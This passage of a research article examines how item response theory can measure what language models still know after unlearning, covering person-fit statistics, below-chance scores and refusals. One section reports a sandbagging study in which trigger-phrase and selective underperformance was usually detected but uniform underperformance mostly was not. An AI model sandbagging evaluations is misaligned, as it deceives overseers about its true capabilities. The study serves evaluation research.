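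A simple multidimensional model shows what the first explanation would do to a measure of remaining knowledge:

logit(P) = θ(general) + θ(target) − b

Suppose two unlearned models both have a target ability of −2, but their general abilities are 0 and 2. On an item with b = 0, the first has a 12% chance of answering correctly and the second has a 50% chance. A scale with one ability would place them 2 logits apart, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the second had kept far more of the forget set, when both know equally little about it.

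Subtracting the reference's θ removes this effect if the unlearned model and the reference have the same general ability. That is roughly true in TOFU when unlearning does little other damage, because both models start from the same base model. WMDP has no such reference. If unlearning lowers general ability by 1 logit, the score on the target questions falls as if the model had forgotten something, even when its knowledge of the subject is intact.

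### Separate scales for the target and the rest

The simplest remedy is to sort the items before testing into those about the target subject and all others, then estimate a separate θ from each set. In the worked example, the model's θ would fall from 1 to −2 on the target items and stay at 1 on the others. Hardy and colleagues similarly advise applying their method of finding faulty items within topics when a test clearly measures several abilities.

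Assigning each item in advance to one of several abilities adds few numbers to estimate. Each item still has one difficulty and one discrimination, and each added ability requires only one more number per language model. In Stewart and colleagues' study of 81 models and 398 items, one ability required estimating 877 numbers, and three abilities with each item assigned to one of them required 1,039. Letting every item depend on all three required 2,631 and predicted hidden answers less well, with a log loss of 0.284 instead of 0.258. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that calibrating each set of items separately loses no information about the items, provided that each item depends on only one ability.

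Separate scales require many more target questions. With 100 target items, the standard error for a model at θ = −2 is about 0.31 logits if b = 0 and there is no guessing, whereas on the full test it seemed to be 0.07. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 950 target items of the same difficulty. Separate scales also leave general reasoning mixed into the target θ.

### A general ability and a target ability

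A bifactor model is meant to separate general reasoning from knowledge of the target subject. Every item depends on general ability, and the target items also depend on a separate ability specific to that subject. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) used a variant with a general ability and several others that they did not define in advance. They fitted it to 65 language models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. From a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, they predicted its accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. The variant's advantage over the one-ability model was much larger on unfamiliar tasks than on new questions from tasks the language model had already attempted.

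For unlearning, a suitable calibration population is hard to assemble. To estimate how strongly an item depends on target knowledge rather than general ability, researchers need models that know more or less about the target subject than their general ability would predict. Few ordinary models fit that description, and testing them on more questions doesn't solve the problem. Researchers would have to train some models with different amounts of the subject left out. Adding unlearned models to the population is easier but could shift the scale.

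The usual way of estimating abilities from short tests makes this worse. Krumdick and colleagues assume that a new model's abilities follow the pattern found in the training models, including the correlations between abilities. That is sensible for an ordinary model, but it biases the estimate for an unlearned model towards the pattern that unlearning was meant to break.

Suppose that, among ordinary models, target ability differs from what general ability predicts with a standard deviation of only 0.3 logits. A model with a known general ability of 1 loses 3 logits on the target subject, then answers 100 target items with b = 0. Combining its answers with the distribution from ordinary models gives an estimated loss of about 1.8 logits, which understates the forgetting by 40%. This happens because almost no ordinary model has such a large gap between its target ability and what its general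 ability predicts. Researchers could avoid the error by using a much wider distribution for target ability, or none at all, and accepting less precise estimates.

### Profiles and maps

Finer methods are useful when unlearning removes some topics and spares others. UNCD's concept profiles can show such gaps, but they need thousands of questions labelled by concept. LSIRM needs no labels, but its map uses three numbers for each model and each item. For BIG-Bench Hard, that is about 21,000 numbers, compared with about 7,000 for the Rasch model. An unlearned model's position on the map could show which questions are now unusually hard for it, but the map partly follows the answer key, so its distances don't measure how much the model knows.

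| Approach | What it estimates | What it needs | Main weakness for unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate scales | one θ for the target, one for the rest | items sorted by subject, several hundred of them on the target | general reasoning stays in the target θ |
| General and target ability | target knowledge apart from general ability | models whose target knowledge and general ability differ | ordinary models contain few such cases |
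| Concept profile | mastery of each concept | thousands of labelled items | no unit like the logit |
| Latent-space map | which items favour which models | many models and items, and a check on answer formats | distances may reflect answer habits |

Separate scales are the most practical starting point, and they also test whether a single θ is enough. If a model's target θ and its θ on the other items differ by much more than their standard errors can explain, a single θ cannot describe the model. In the worked example, the two differ by 3 logits with a standard error of about 0.3. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' person-fit statistic, which flags improbable patterns of right and wrong answers, could detect a similar problem without sorting the items first, but it would not identify which subject is affected.

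The forget set itself may need more than one θ. A method could erase eight of TOFU's fictitious authors and leave two untouched, and a single θ would hide this, just as the θ for the whole test hid the loss of one subject. But each author has only 20 questions. Even if every question's difficulty matched the model's ability exactly and guessing were impossible, the standard error for one author would be about 0.45 logits, so only large differences between authors would be detectable.

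## Whether questions keep their difficulty after unlearning

Comparing an unlearned model with the never-trained reference on one scale requires measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) gives the psychometrician Meredith's 1993 definition, under which test-takers at the same true level must have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. An unlearned model and an ordinary model that are both at θ = 0 should therefore have the same chance of answering each question correctly.

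An item shows differential item functioning if ordinary and unlearned models of the same ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 for ordinary models and 1.5 for unlearned ones. At an ability of θ = 0, an ordinary model has a 50% chance of answering correctly and an unlearned model has an 18% chance. If researchers still use the old difficulty, the item makes the unlearned model look less able than it is.

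Only the difference between ability (θ) and item difficulty (b) affects the answers, so raising every item's difficulty by 1.5 logits has the same effect as lowering ability by 1.5 logits. Researchers can therefore detect differential item functioning only when some items change in difficulty more than others.

### Sliding down the scale or losing facts at random

Unlearning could lower a model's ability, so that it fails the hard items first and answers like an ordinary model that never knew as much. It could also make the model lose facts at random, regardless of their difficulty.

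Suppose a model with ability θ = 2 takes a test with 50 easy items (b = −2) and 50 hard ones (b = 2). The table compares a drop in ability to θ = 0 with a random loss that leaves the same number of correct answers. In the random case, the model keeps 67% of its correct answers at each difficulty level.

| Items | Correct before unlearning | After a slide | After random loss | θ implied by the random-loss column |
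| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (b = −2) | 98% | 88% | 66% | −1.3 |
| Hard (b = 2) | 50% | 12% | 34% | 1.3 |
| All | 74% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Under the Rasch model, both unlearned models get θ = 0 on the full test. After a slide, the easy and hard halves would each give 0 as well. After random loss, the easy half gives −1.3 and the hard half gives 1.3, so the estimate depends on which questions the researcher chose. Avoiding that dependence was the main reason for using the scale.

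θ is a fair summary of what the model still knows only if unlearning lowers the model's ability and leaves the relative difficulty of the questions unchanged. If unlearning removes knowledge at random, the original ability of 2 together with a retention rate of 67% would describe the model better.

Research on forgetting in general gives some support to the idea that models lose hard items first. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024), language models learned various tasks and then went through a forgetting procedure. The examples they learned first were typically the last they forgot, although the correlation was modest. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, found a strong version of the same pattern in image classifiers that forgot old tasks while learning new ones. Both results support the idea if models learn easy material first.

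By contrast, *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) found that models forgot hard images more slowly than easy ones. It measured forgetting by how well a privacy attack could identify an example as part of the training data. Such an attack detects traces of a particular example, and these may last longer than the ability to answer a question about it. None of the three studies used item difficulties from a calibrated scale.

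### Popular facts and rare facts

Studies of which facts resist unlearning provide more direct evidence. Many of these studies sort facts by how often they appear in ordinary text. Language models tend to know common facts better, so high frequency is a rough proxy for low difficulty.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained GPT-2 models on invented biographies and found that those appearing more often in the training data were harder to unlearn. They saw a similar trend with real facts in OLMo-7B. Unlearning would produce this pattern if it lowered a model's ability but left question difficulties unchanged, because the model would keep answering the easiest questions longest, here those about the most frequent facts.

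Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, got a more complicated result with DUET, a set of 28,600 questions based on facts from Wikidata. They measured each fact's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions and sister sites that link to its subject and its answer. They compared the released LLaMA-3.1-8B with a copy trained further on all the DUET facts. Each unlearning run used gradient ascent, gradient difference or negative preference optimization to target either the most popular 5% or the rarest 5% of the facts about cities.

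Another language model scored the answers' accuracy from 0 to 1. The ranges in the table cover the three methods. The last column converts these scores to logits by treating them as shares of correct answers, which is only roughly right.

| Version of LLaMA-3.1-8B | Facts to remove | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released | rare | 0.58 | 0.35–0.37 | 0.9–1.0 |
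| Released | popular | 0.92 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Further trained | rare | 0.77 | 0.51–0.57 | 0.9–1.2 |
| Further trained | popular | 0.86 | 0.25–0.28 | 2.8–2.9 |

In the released model, popular and rare facts lost the same amount in logits, so a single drop in ability (θ) could explain both losses. The popular facts seem to resist unlearning because their score fell by only about half as much as that of the rare facts. In the further-trained model, the popular facts lost two to three times as much as the rare ones in logits, which no single change in θ can explain. Relative to the rare facts, the popular ones became nearly 2 logits harder.

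Borisiuk and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that unlearning acted as extra practice for the released model, because word overlap with the correct answer rose from 0.77 to at least 0.91 when they tried to remove popular facts. But judged accuracy fell in the same runs, so the rise in overlap may come from a change in how the model phrased its answers.

The pattern also depends on the model and the method. With gradient difference, the further-trained LLaMA lost 0.9 logits on rare facts and 2.9 on popular ones. A further-trained Gemma model lost 1.9 on rare facts and 0.2 on popular ones.

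*The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 11,600 questions from PopQA, a dataset that rates popularity by Wikipedia page views. Before extra training, LLaMA-3 8B scored 0.54 on the most popular 15% of questions and 0.05 on the rarest 15%, so the popular questions were about 3 logits easier. The researchers then trained the model on all the questions, which raised both scores to almost 1, and tried to remove a tenth of the facts.

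| Method | Score on rare facts after removing them | Score on popular facts after removing them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gradient difference | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Their conclusion that popular facts are harder to remove holds in this table for representation misdirection and gradient difference, but not for the other two methods. Removing popular facts did do more damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep. When gradient ascent removed them, the score on the retain set fell from 0.99 to 0.41, compared with 0.87 when it removed rare facts.

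Gemma 7B fits the conclusion better, but its raw scores exaggerate the difference between the drops on rare and popular facts. Negative preference optimization lowered its score from 0.46 to 0.32 on rare facts and from 0.91 to 0.87 on popular ones. These drops of 0.14 and 0.04 correspond to about 0.6 and 0.4 logits.

Both studies used separate runs to unlearn popular and rare facts, so their results don't show which facts a model would forget first if one run targeted both. A direct test would put easy and hard facts into the same forget set.

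Even so, the results cast doubt on using one set of item difficulties for all unlearned models. Knowledge from further training, as in TOFU, seems to respond differently to unlearning than knowledge from a model's original training, as in WMDP. *PULSE* (2025) found a related contrast in models that handle both images and text. Unlearning knowledge from further training reduced their general ability by at most about 10%, compared with over 90% for knowledge from the original training.

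### Differences in how a model stores a fact

Popularity cannot fully explain why some facts are harder to remove than others, because TOFU's invented facts also differ in how hard they are to remove. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the model by tracing the circuit behind each answer, meaning the internal connections that contribute most to it.

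They first searched for a group of facts that unlearning removes easily and a group that it fails to remove. They repeated the search five times and kept only the facts that came up every time. The circuits of these two groups serve as reference points. Any other fact gets a score based on how similar its circuit is to each of them:

difficulty = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

Here s_E is a fact's similarity to the easily removed group, and s_H is its similarity to the resistant group. A fact with s_E = 0.8 and s_H = 0.4 scores 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so it should be fairly easy to remove.

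Cheng and colleagues used the scores to build easier and harder forget sets from TOFU, then ran four unlearning methods with unchanged settings. On their measure of unlearning success, where 100 is best, the standard forget set averaged 57.8, the easy set 61.1 and the hard set 43.7. All four methods scored lower on the hard set, by 10 to 18 points. Facts that were easy to remove relied more on connections in the early and middle layers, while resistant facts relied more on connections near the output.

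How hard a fact is to unlearn is separate from b, which reflects how many models know the fact before unlearning. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the two. If they are unrelated, unlearning would remove facts in an order that is random on the b scale, even though that order would be predictable from the circuits.

The circuit score isn't ready to be used as a correction. Finding the reference groups requires running unlearning, so the score depends partly on the unlearning method, although scores built with two different methods correlated at 0.76. An alternative measure, which tests how much a slight disturbance to the weights changes a fact's probability, correlated with the circuit score at −0.27, so facts that look resistant on one measure tend, weakly, to look easy on the other.

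### The same fact in different words

An item is a question in a particular wording, so two items can test the same fact. Yang and Yeung (2026) provide strong evidence in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* that unlearning can affect two such items differently.

Nine small language models, with between 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, learned two sets of made-up facts, one to forget and one to keep. Each had a reference model trained on the same text without the facts to forget. Repeating this with different random seeds gave 45 pairs of models. Several unlearning methods then produced 820 unlearned versions, which were compared with the references.

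A common way to judge an unlearned model is to check whether its predictions match the reference model's on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung tested the models that passed this check on paraphrases that neither stage had used. These models gave the right answers a much higher log-probability than a model that had never learned the facts would, by a mean of 2.82 nats (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16).

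A nat is a unit of log-probability, and an increase of 2.82 nats makes a probability about 17 times as high. Chance differences between training runs are smaller. When Yang and Yeung retrained the reference from scratch, 90% of the facts typically moved by less than 0.93 nats.

Gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and a third method that trains on the forget-set text mostly suppressed the phrasings they had trained on. A statistical test detected surviving knowledge in 77% to 87% of their results. Methods that edit the weights directly, such as task vectors, also made the model forget under new phrasings, but they did more damage to the facts it should have kept.

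The setting was artificial, with small models that each had only four facts to forget. But the mechanism is plausible in larger models, because lowering the probability of an answer after one sentence does not necessarily lower it after every other sentence with the same meaning.

In item response theory terms, unlearning has changed the items' difficulty by an amount that depends on their wording. Suppose an old wording and a paraphrase of the same question both have difficulty b = 0 before unlearning. Afterwards, the model answers the old wording as the reference would and the paraphrase much better. A test made of old wordings then gives a residual knowledge of zero, while a test made of paraphrases gives a positive value. If the odds of a correct answer changed by the same factor as the probabilities in Yang and Yeung's experiment, the two results would differ by about 2.8 logits.

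One can also attribute the gap to the model. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Masked Advantage*, a study of about 80 language models and 13 languages other than English. They assumed that a question is equally difficult in every language and gave each model a separate ability for each language. On questions that needed no local knowledge, abilities averaged 0.79 logits lower in the local language than in English. The same approach would give an unlearned model one ability (θ) for old wordings and another for new ones.

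If all the old wordings shift in difficulty by the same amount, the two descriptions fit the answers equally well. Estimating separate abilities is more useful, because the θ for new wordings is the better guide to what the model still knows. Researchers should therefore measure residual knowledge with questions whose wording was not used in unlearning. They should also avoid counting several paraphrases of one fact as independent evidence, since a model that can answer one will probably answer the others.

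### Person fit: checking the answers of one model

We can't tell from a single unlearned model whether an item's difficulty has changed, because the model gives only one answer to each item. But we can check whether the model's estimated ability, θ, makes sense by measuring person fit, which is how probable its pattern of right and wrong answers is for a test-taker with that ability.

Take ten items without guessing, five with b = −2 and five with b = 2, and a model that answers five correctly. The Rasch model gives θ = 0 whichever five they are, because only the total counts. At that ability, the chance of success is 88% on each easy item and 12% on each hard one. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the answers that occurred:

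- If the five easy items survive, every answer is the expected one, and the sum is 10 × ln(0.881) = −1.3.
- If the five hard items survive, every answer is a surprise, and the sum is 10 × ln(0.119) = −21.3.

The first pattern is about 500 million times as probable as the second, although both give the same estimate of ability.

The log-likelihood also depends on the number of items and their difficulties, so it needs a yardstick. The statistic l_z subtracts the value that one would expect at the estimated ability and divides by the standard deviation:

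l_z = (l − E) / √V

E = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

V = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P / (1 − P))]²

Here l is the observed log-likelihood, and the sums run over the items. In the example, E is −3.7 and √V is 2.05. The l_z is 1.2 for the model that kept the easy items and −8.6 for the one that kept the hard items. A strongly negative value means the answers do not fit the estimated ability.

The l_z statistic can distinguish a slide from random loss. In the earlier 100-item example, it averages around 0 after a slide and about −6.7 after random loss, even though the total score is the same. The difference would be smaller if the items were closer together in difficulty. On multiple-choice tests, the calculation has to include the guessing floor, because otherwise lucky guesses on hard items would look like knowledge that unexpectedly survived unlearning.

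Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person fit in their safety study, using 196 requests from HarmBench. They told language models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. This instruction applied to every request in uniform runs, but in selective runs it applied only to the model's weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The experiment was meant to imitate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The instruction raised θ instead of lowering it, because the benchmark rewards refusals.

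The researchers flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or less, a cutoff that also flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models.

| Where the instruction applied | Runs flagged | Share flagged | Typical change in θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weakest category | 28 of 31 | 90% | 0.2 to 0.4 logits |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 | 97% | 0.2 to 0.4 logits |
| Every request | 11 of 31 | 35% | 1.7 logits |

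Person fit caught most of the selective runs but missed most of the uniform ones. A model that becomes more cautious about everything gives much the same answers as a naturally cautious model, so its response pattern looks normal. The researchers caught 84% of the uniform runs by comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model. That check would be little help after unlearning, when a change in θ is expected.

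If l_z followed a standard normal distribution, 10% of ordinary models would score below −1.28. In fact, 10% score below −0.87, so researchers who apply person fit to unlearning should base the cutoff on the scores of real models rather than a statistical table.

The researchers changed the instructions, not the weights, and measured refusal instead of knowledge, so they did not test unlearned models. The result suggests that person fit could reveal a model that has lost some topics or wordings and kept others. It would probably miss a model that withholds answers equally across all questions about the forget set.

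### Re-estimating the difficulties

With many unlearned models, researchers can test whether the items keep their difficulty. They would estimate each item's difficulty once from ordinary models and once from unlearned models, put both sets of estimates on the same scale, and compare them item by item.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) checked whether questions keep their difficulty when translated. They tested about 100 language models on two benchmarks, MGSM (school mathematics problems in 11 languages) and a version of MMLU in seven languages. They fitted a Rasch model for each language and compared the difficulties with those in English.

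The models are weaker in some languages, so raw difficulties are not comparable between languages. Dhar and colleagues aligned the scales with anchor items, the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. If the anchors are on average 1 logit harder in Swahili, a question that is 2.5 logits harder has shifted by 1.5 logits beyond the general effect. For each remaining question, they tested whether this extra shift was large relative to its standard error, correcting for the large number of tests.

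On average, difficulty shifted significantly for 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions. The mean shift over all tested questions was 1.14 logits in mathematics and 1.50 in MMLU. These results count against Zhang and colleagues' assumption that translation leaves a question's difficulty unchanged. They also show that a change of wording can shift difficulty by more than a logit when the facts and the models stay the same.

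For unlearning, the second group would be unlearned models. They should be made with several methods and from several original models, because the popularity studies suggest that each combination could change the questions' difficulty differently. The anchor questions should come from the forget set's subject. Questions on other subjects would measure the general ability that unlearning is supposed to preserve, so they could not show how far the target ability has fallen.

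Choosing anchors is the weakest step. Picking the items that moved least assumes that some items kept their difficulty relative to one another. If unlearning made popular facts harder and didn't affect rare ones, anchors from the rare half would make the popular items look harder, while anchors from the popular half would make the rare items look easier. The data would show that the relative difficulty of the two groups had changed, but not which group to use as anchors to get the right θ.

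The precision of an item's estimated difficulty also depends on the number of models. If about half of them answer the item correctly, the standard error is 0.2 logits with 100 ordinary models and 0.45 logits with 20 unlearned models. The item's difficulty would have to change by about 1 logit before we could distinguish the change from chance. Twenty unlearned copies of one original model would provide even less information.

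Researchers with few unlearned models can still compare the average difficulty of groups of items defined in advance, such as popular and rare facts or old and new wordings. Errors in the individual difficulty estimates partly cancel in a group average, so smaller shifts can be detected. If only a few items have changed in difficulty, researchers can drop them and estimate θ again. If whole groups have shifted relative to each other, they should report a separate θ for each group.

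## What a very low score means

Even if every question keeps its difficulty, an unlearned model can get one wrong for four different reasons.

- The knowledge is gone, and the model guesses.
- The model refuses to answer or returns an empty reply.
- The model avoids the right option. It can still tell which option is right, but unlearning has made that option improbable.
- The model's language has broken down, so its output no longer depends on the question.

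A standard item response model scores all four cases as 0 and lowers θ. But a language model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge, and one that avoids the right option must have some of it. Broken output doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge.

### Little precision near the floor

A model that has truly forgotten the material is also hard to measure. Its score on four-choice questions approaches 25%, where lucky guesses hide small differences in knowledge. In the three-parameter model, the information from one item is

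I = a² × (1 − P)/P × [(P − c)/(1 − c)]²

The table applies this formula to 100 items with a = 1 and c = 0.25 and repeats the earlier standard errors without guessing for comparison.

| Model's θ | Expected correct answers, with guessing | Standard error without guessing | Standard error with guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| equal to the difficulty | 62.5 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 logit below | 45.2 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
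| 2 logits below | 33.9 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 3 logits below | 28.6 | 0.47 | 1.33 |
| 4 logits below | 26.3 | 0.75 | 3.33 |

Successful unlearning moves a model to the part of the scale where the test measures ability least precisely. A model three logits below the items should get 3.6 more answers right than a model that knows nothing, but luck alone typically shifts the total by 4.5. Reducing the error in the ability estimate to 0.26 logits at that level would take about 2,700 items.

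WMDP is long enough to reduce the problem. If its 1,273 biology items were equally difficult, Zephyr-7B's drop from 65.5% to 29.3% after unlearning would lower its ability estimate from 0.16 to −2.80 logits and raise the standard error from 0.07 to 0.31. One percentage point corresponds to about 0.05 logits at the higher score and 0.28 at the lower one.

On shorter tests, the assumed distribution of abilities can affect a model's estimated ability more than its answers do, moving the estimate towards the calibration population's average. Assuming a standard normal distribution adds the equivalent of 1 unit of information, while 100 answers from a model three logits below the items add only 0.56.

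Researchers can regain precision by adding easier questions, ideally ones near the reference's ability. Questions that are too hard leave little room to compare unlearning methods. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) excluded a benchmark of invented people for this reason. The original model got only 18.9% of the forget questions right, and the reference got 6.2%. Any difference between unlearning methods within that range would be about as large as the sampling error on 100 questions.

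### The same problem at the ceiling

Models that get nearly every answer right on a safety benchmark can still have very different θ values. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to 77 language models' responses to 1,000 hostile prompts, with a high θ meaning safe behaviour. Sixty-seven of the models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

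Spagliardi and colleagues see this spread as extra resolution among the safest models. Some of it may be, but a model that scores 99.9% gave only one unsafe response in 1,000. If all the items were equally difficult and had a discrimination of 1, a second unsafe response would lower θ by 0.69 logits, which is less than the standard error of about 1 logit. Their check that the fitted model reproduces each item's safety rate doesn't show how much of the spread is real resolution, because it uses the same responses as the fit.

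### Scores below chance

In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Llama-3-8B answered only 13.9% of UNCD's four-choice questions correctly after unlearning with gradient ascent. With a guessing floor of 0.25, no value of θ predicts a score below 25%. Chance variation cannot explain the result either, because on about 34,000 questions it would typically shift the score by only 0.2 percentage points.

Removing the guessing floor doesn't help. If the items have a difficulty of 0, the Rasch model, which has no floor, gives the unlearned model an ability of −1.82 and a blind guesser −1.10. The unlearned model then seems to know less than a guesser who knows nothing.

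The model also scored 1.00 for fluency, the lowest possible on a scale from 1 to 10. But empty or garbled replies cannot explain its low test score, because UNCD does not use written replies. It takes whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability. The two likely explanations are that the model avoids the right options or that it favours one letter regardless of the question. If that letter is correct for only 14% of the questions, always choosing it gives a score of 14%.

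The other results better fit a habit of choosing certain answer letters. The same model scored 16.0% on UNCD's questions about ordinary computer science, knowledge it was supposed to keep, but 28.6% on MMLU. Avoiding answers about cyberattacks would not explain the low score on ordinary computer science. A letter habit would explain both low UNCD scores if UNCD's correct answers are unevenly spread over the letters.

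After gradient ascent with retain-set training, Llama-3-8B scored 16.8% on the cyberattack questions. General breakdown can't explain this, because the model had a fluency score of 3.97 and scored 59.8% on MMLU, close to the original 62.2%. It was either avoiding right answers about cyberattacks or favoring certain answer letters on that subject alone.

Rotating the options would separate the two explanations. Each question would appear four times, with every option once in each position. A model that always picks the same letter would then score exactly 25%, while a model that avoids the correct answer wherever it appears would score below 25%.

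A score that stays below chance is evidence of knowledge, because a model must recognize the right option to avoid it consistently. Someone could also use this pattern to find the right answer more often than by chance. If a model's first choice is right only 13.9% of the time, discarding it and guessing among the other three options succeeds 28.7% of the time. If the model always gives the right option the lowest probability, choosing the least probable option succeeds every time.

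A score of zero can still come from a habit of giving the same answer. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, tested a method that hides facts about a person by training the model on false ones. When they asked yes-or-no questions about the person, the model got 0% right if the answer was "no" and 100% right if it was "yes", because it had learned to say "yes" whenever the name appeared. On a test where every correct answer was "no", this habit would have looked like perfect avoidance of the right answer.

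### Forcing the model to choose

A model that refuses can still show what it knows if researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the answer letters. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, did this with 120 questions about invented people, using a model that handles images and text. They also calculated a margin for each question:

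margin = ln P(right option) − ln P(most probable wrong option)

A positive margin means the model scores the right option higher than any other. Two versions in the table kept the original weights and only refused to answer, one because of an instruction and the other because the researchers altered its internal activity as it ran. FASD is Chen and colleagues' unlearning method, which suppresses the answers and trains the model to say it doesn't know.

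| Version of the model | Correct in the normal test | Correct when forced | Average margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.7% | 64.2% | 1.30 |
| Told to say "I don't know" | 0% | 43.3% | −0.24 |
| Internally steered to refuse | 0% | 45.8% | 0.16 |
| FASD | 5.0% | 15.8% | −3.69 |

The normal test would put both refusing versions at the bottom of the scale, although their weights still hold everything the original knew. Forced choice reveals much, but not all, of that knowledge. Assuming a guessing floor of 0.25 and equally difficult items, the refusing versions are still 1.0 to 1.2 logits below the original. A forced-choice estimate can therefore be too low when a model's tendency to refuse also interferes with its choice of letter.

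Chen and colleagues conclude that the model no longer prefers or avoids the right answer, although FASD's score of 15.8% is below chance and could suggest avoidance. The right option came last on only 24% of the questions, about as often as chance would predict, and rotating the options raised the score to 27.7%. Their conclusion holds for these questions, but the same model got 40% right on reworded questions with altered images.

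A model that knows nothing prefers a wrong option on about three quarters of four-choice questions, so its average margin is normally negative. The size of that negative margin depends on how confidently the model guesses. Researchers should therefore compare a model's margin with that of a never-trained reference instead of with zero.

Sun and colleagues used a related measure, the entropy of the probabilities over five options, which is highest when all are equally probable. The model trained on false facts scored 36.7% with an entropy of 1.10, so it still favoured some options. Their own method, DF-MCQ, gave 18.9% and the maximum entropy, 1.61. DF-MCQ trains the model to spread its probability evenly over multiple-choice options, so this result shows that the training worked in this format but is weaker evidence that the model no longer knows the fact.

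Researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the option letters or to the full text of the options, and *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that the two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same unlearned model.

Together, these checks separate the four causes fairly well.

| Cause of the low score | Forced choice with rotated options | Questions the model should still answer | Implication |
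| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge is gone | about the same as the reference | normal scores | no sign of remaining knowledge |
| Refusal hiding knowledge | above the reference | normal scores | knowledge remains |
| Avoidance | below chance | normal scores | knowledge remains |
| Broken language | near chance | low scores | no conclusion about knowledge |

### Recording refusals and empty replies

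Forced choice is not always possible, because the probabilities are not available for many commercial models. Researchers should then at least record refusals separately from wrong answers. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) marks a reply as invalid if it contains no usable letter, several conflicting letters, a letter not among the options, or a refusal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, also separates blank replies from replies that reach no conclusion. Gemini 2.0 left 20.5% of its multiple-choice questions blank.

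How researchers score refusals can change θ a lot. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 items, all with b = 0 and c = 0.25, and gets 25 of the other 40 right.

- Counting refusals as wrong gives a score of 25%, which has no finite θ.
- Treating refusals as missing gives 62.5% and a θ of 0.
- Crediting each refusal as a blind guess, worth a quarter of a correct answer, gives 40% and a θ of −1.39.

FUSE counted empty replies as wrong, while GIM treated failed replies as missing. GIM's choice makes sense when replies fail because of technical faults unrelated to the question. Refusals after unlearning do depend on the question, because the training aims them at the forget set. If a model answers only the harmless questions and refuses those whose answers it still knows, treating refusals as missing hides that knowledge. When the three scoring rules give very different values, the answers do not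 support a single θ, and the refusal rate is more useful.

### Learning from the wrong option

Ordinary scoring treats all wrong answers alike. Bock's nominal response model, from 1972, also uses the particular option that a test-taker chose. Each option k has a slope a and an intercept d, and the probability of choosing it is

P(k) = exp(a_k θ + d_k) / Σ exp(a_j θ + d_j)

where the sum runs over all the options. The slope controls how an option's appeal changes with ability, and the intercept sets its general appeal. In an invented four-choice item, the right answer has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, a near miss has 0.2 and 0.7, and each of two poor options has −0.6 and −0.1.

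| Ability (θ) | Right answer | Near miss | Two poor options together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| 0 | 14% | 45% | 41% |
| −2 | 1% | 18% | 81% |

When a strong model answers wrongly, it usually picks the option closest to correct, while a weak model usually picks a poor one. The probability of the right answer can also fall below 25%, because the nominal response model sets no fixed minimum for it.

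*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied an extended item response model to 189 language models and 31,554 questions. Knowing which wrong option a language model preferred roughly doubled the average information per item, which would reduce the standard error by about 29%. Abilities estimated from the wrong answers alone ranked the language models in much the same order as the full data did (rank correlation 0.94).

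Their extensions are especially relevant to broken models. One allows each language model to prefer certain answer positions. Another gives it a fallback pattern, with a weight of

G = 1 / (1 + exp(−w + κ(θ − b)))

where w and κ are the same for all models and items. As an item becomes too hard for a model, G approaches 1 and the predicted answer depends on the model's habits instead of the content. These additions matter. Abilities from the full version had a rank correlation of 0.92 with human preferences among 48 models, compared with 0.87 for plain accuracy and at most 0.83 for the nominal model without them.

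The method could also help detect avoidance. A model that retains knowledge of the subject but avoids the right option might still choose nearly correct ones, as strong models do when they are wrong. Its wrong answers would then give a much higher estimate of θ than its number of correct answers would. But Fei and colleagues calibrated the options on ordinary models, and unlearning could change which wrong options a model chooses.

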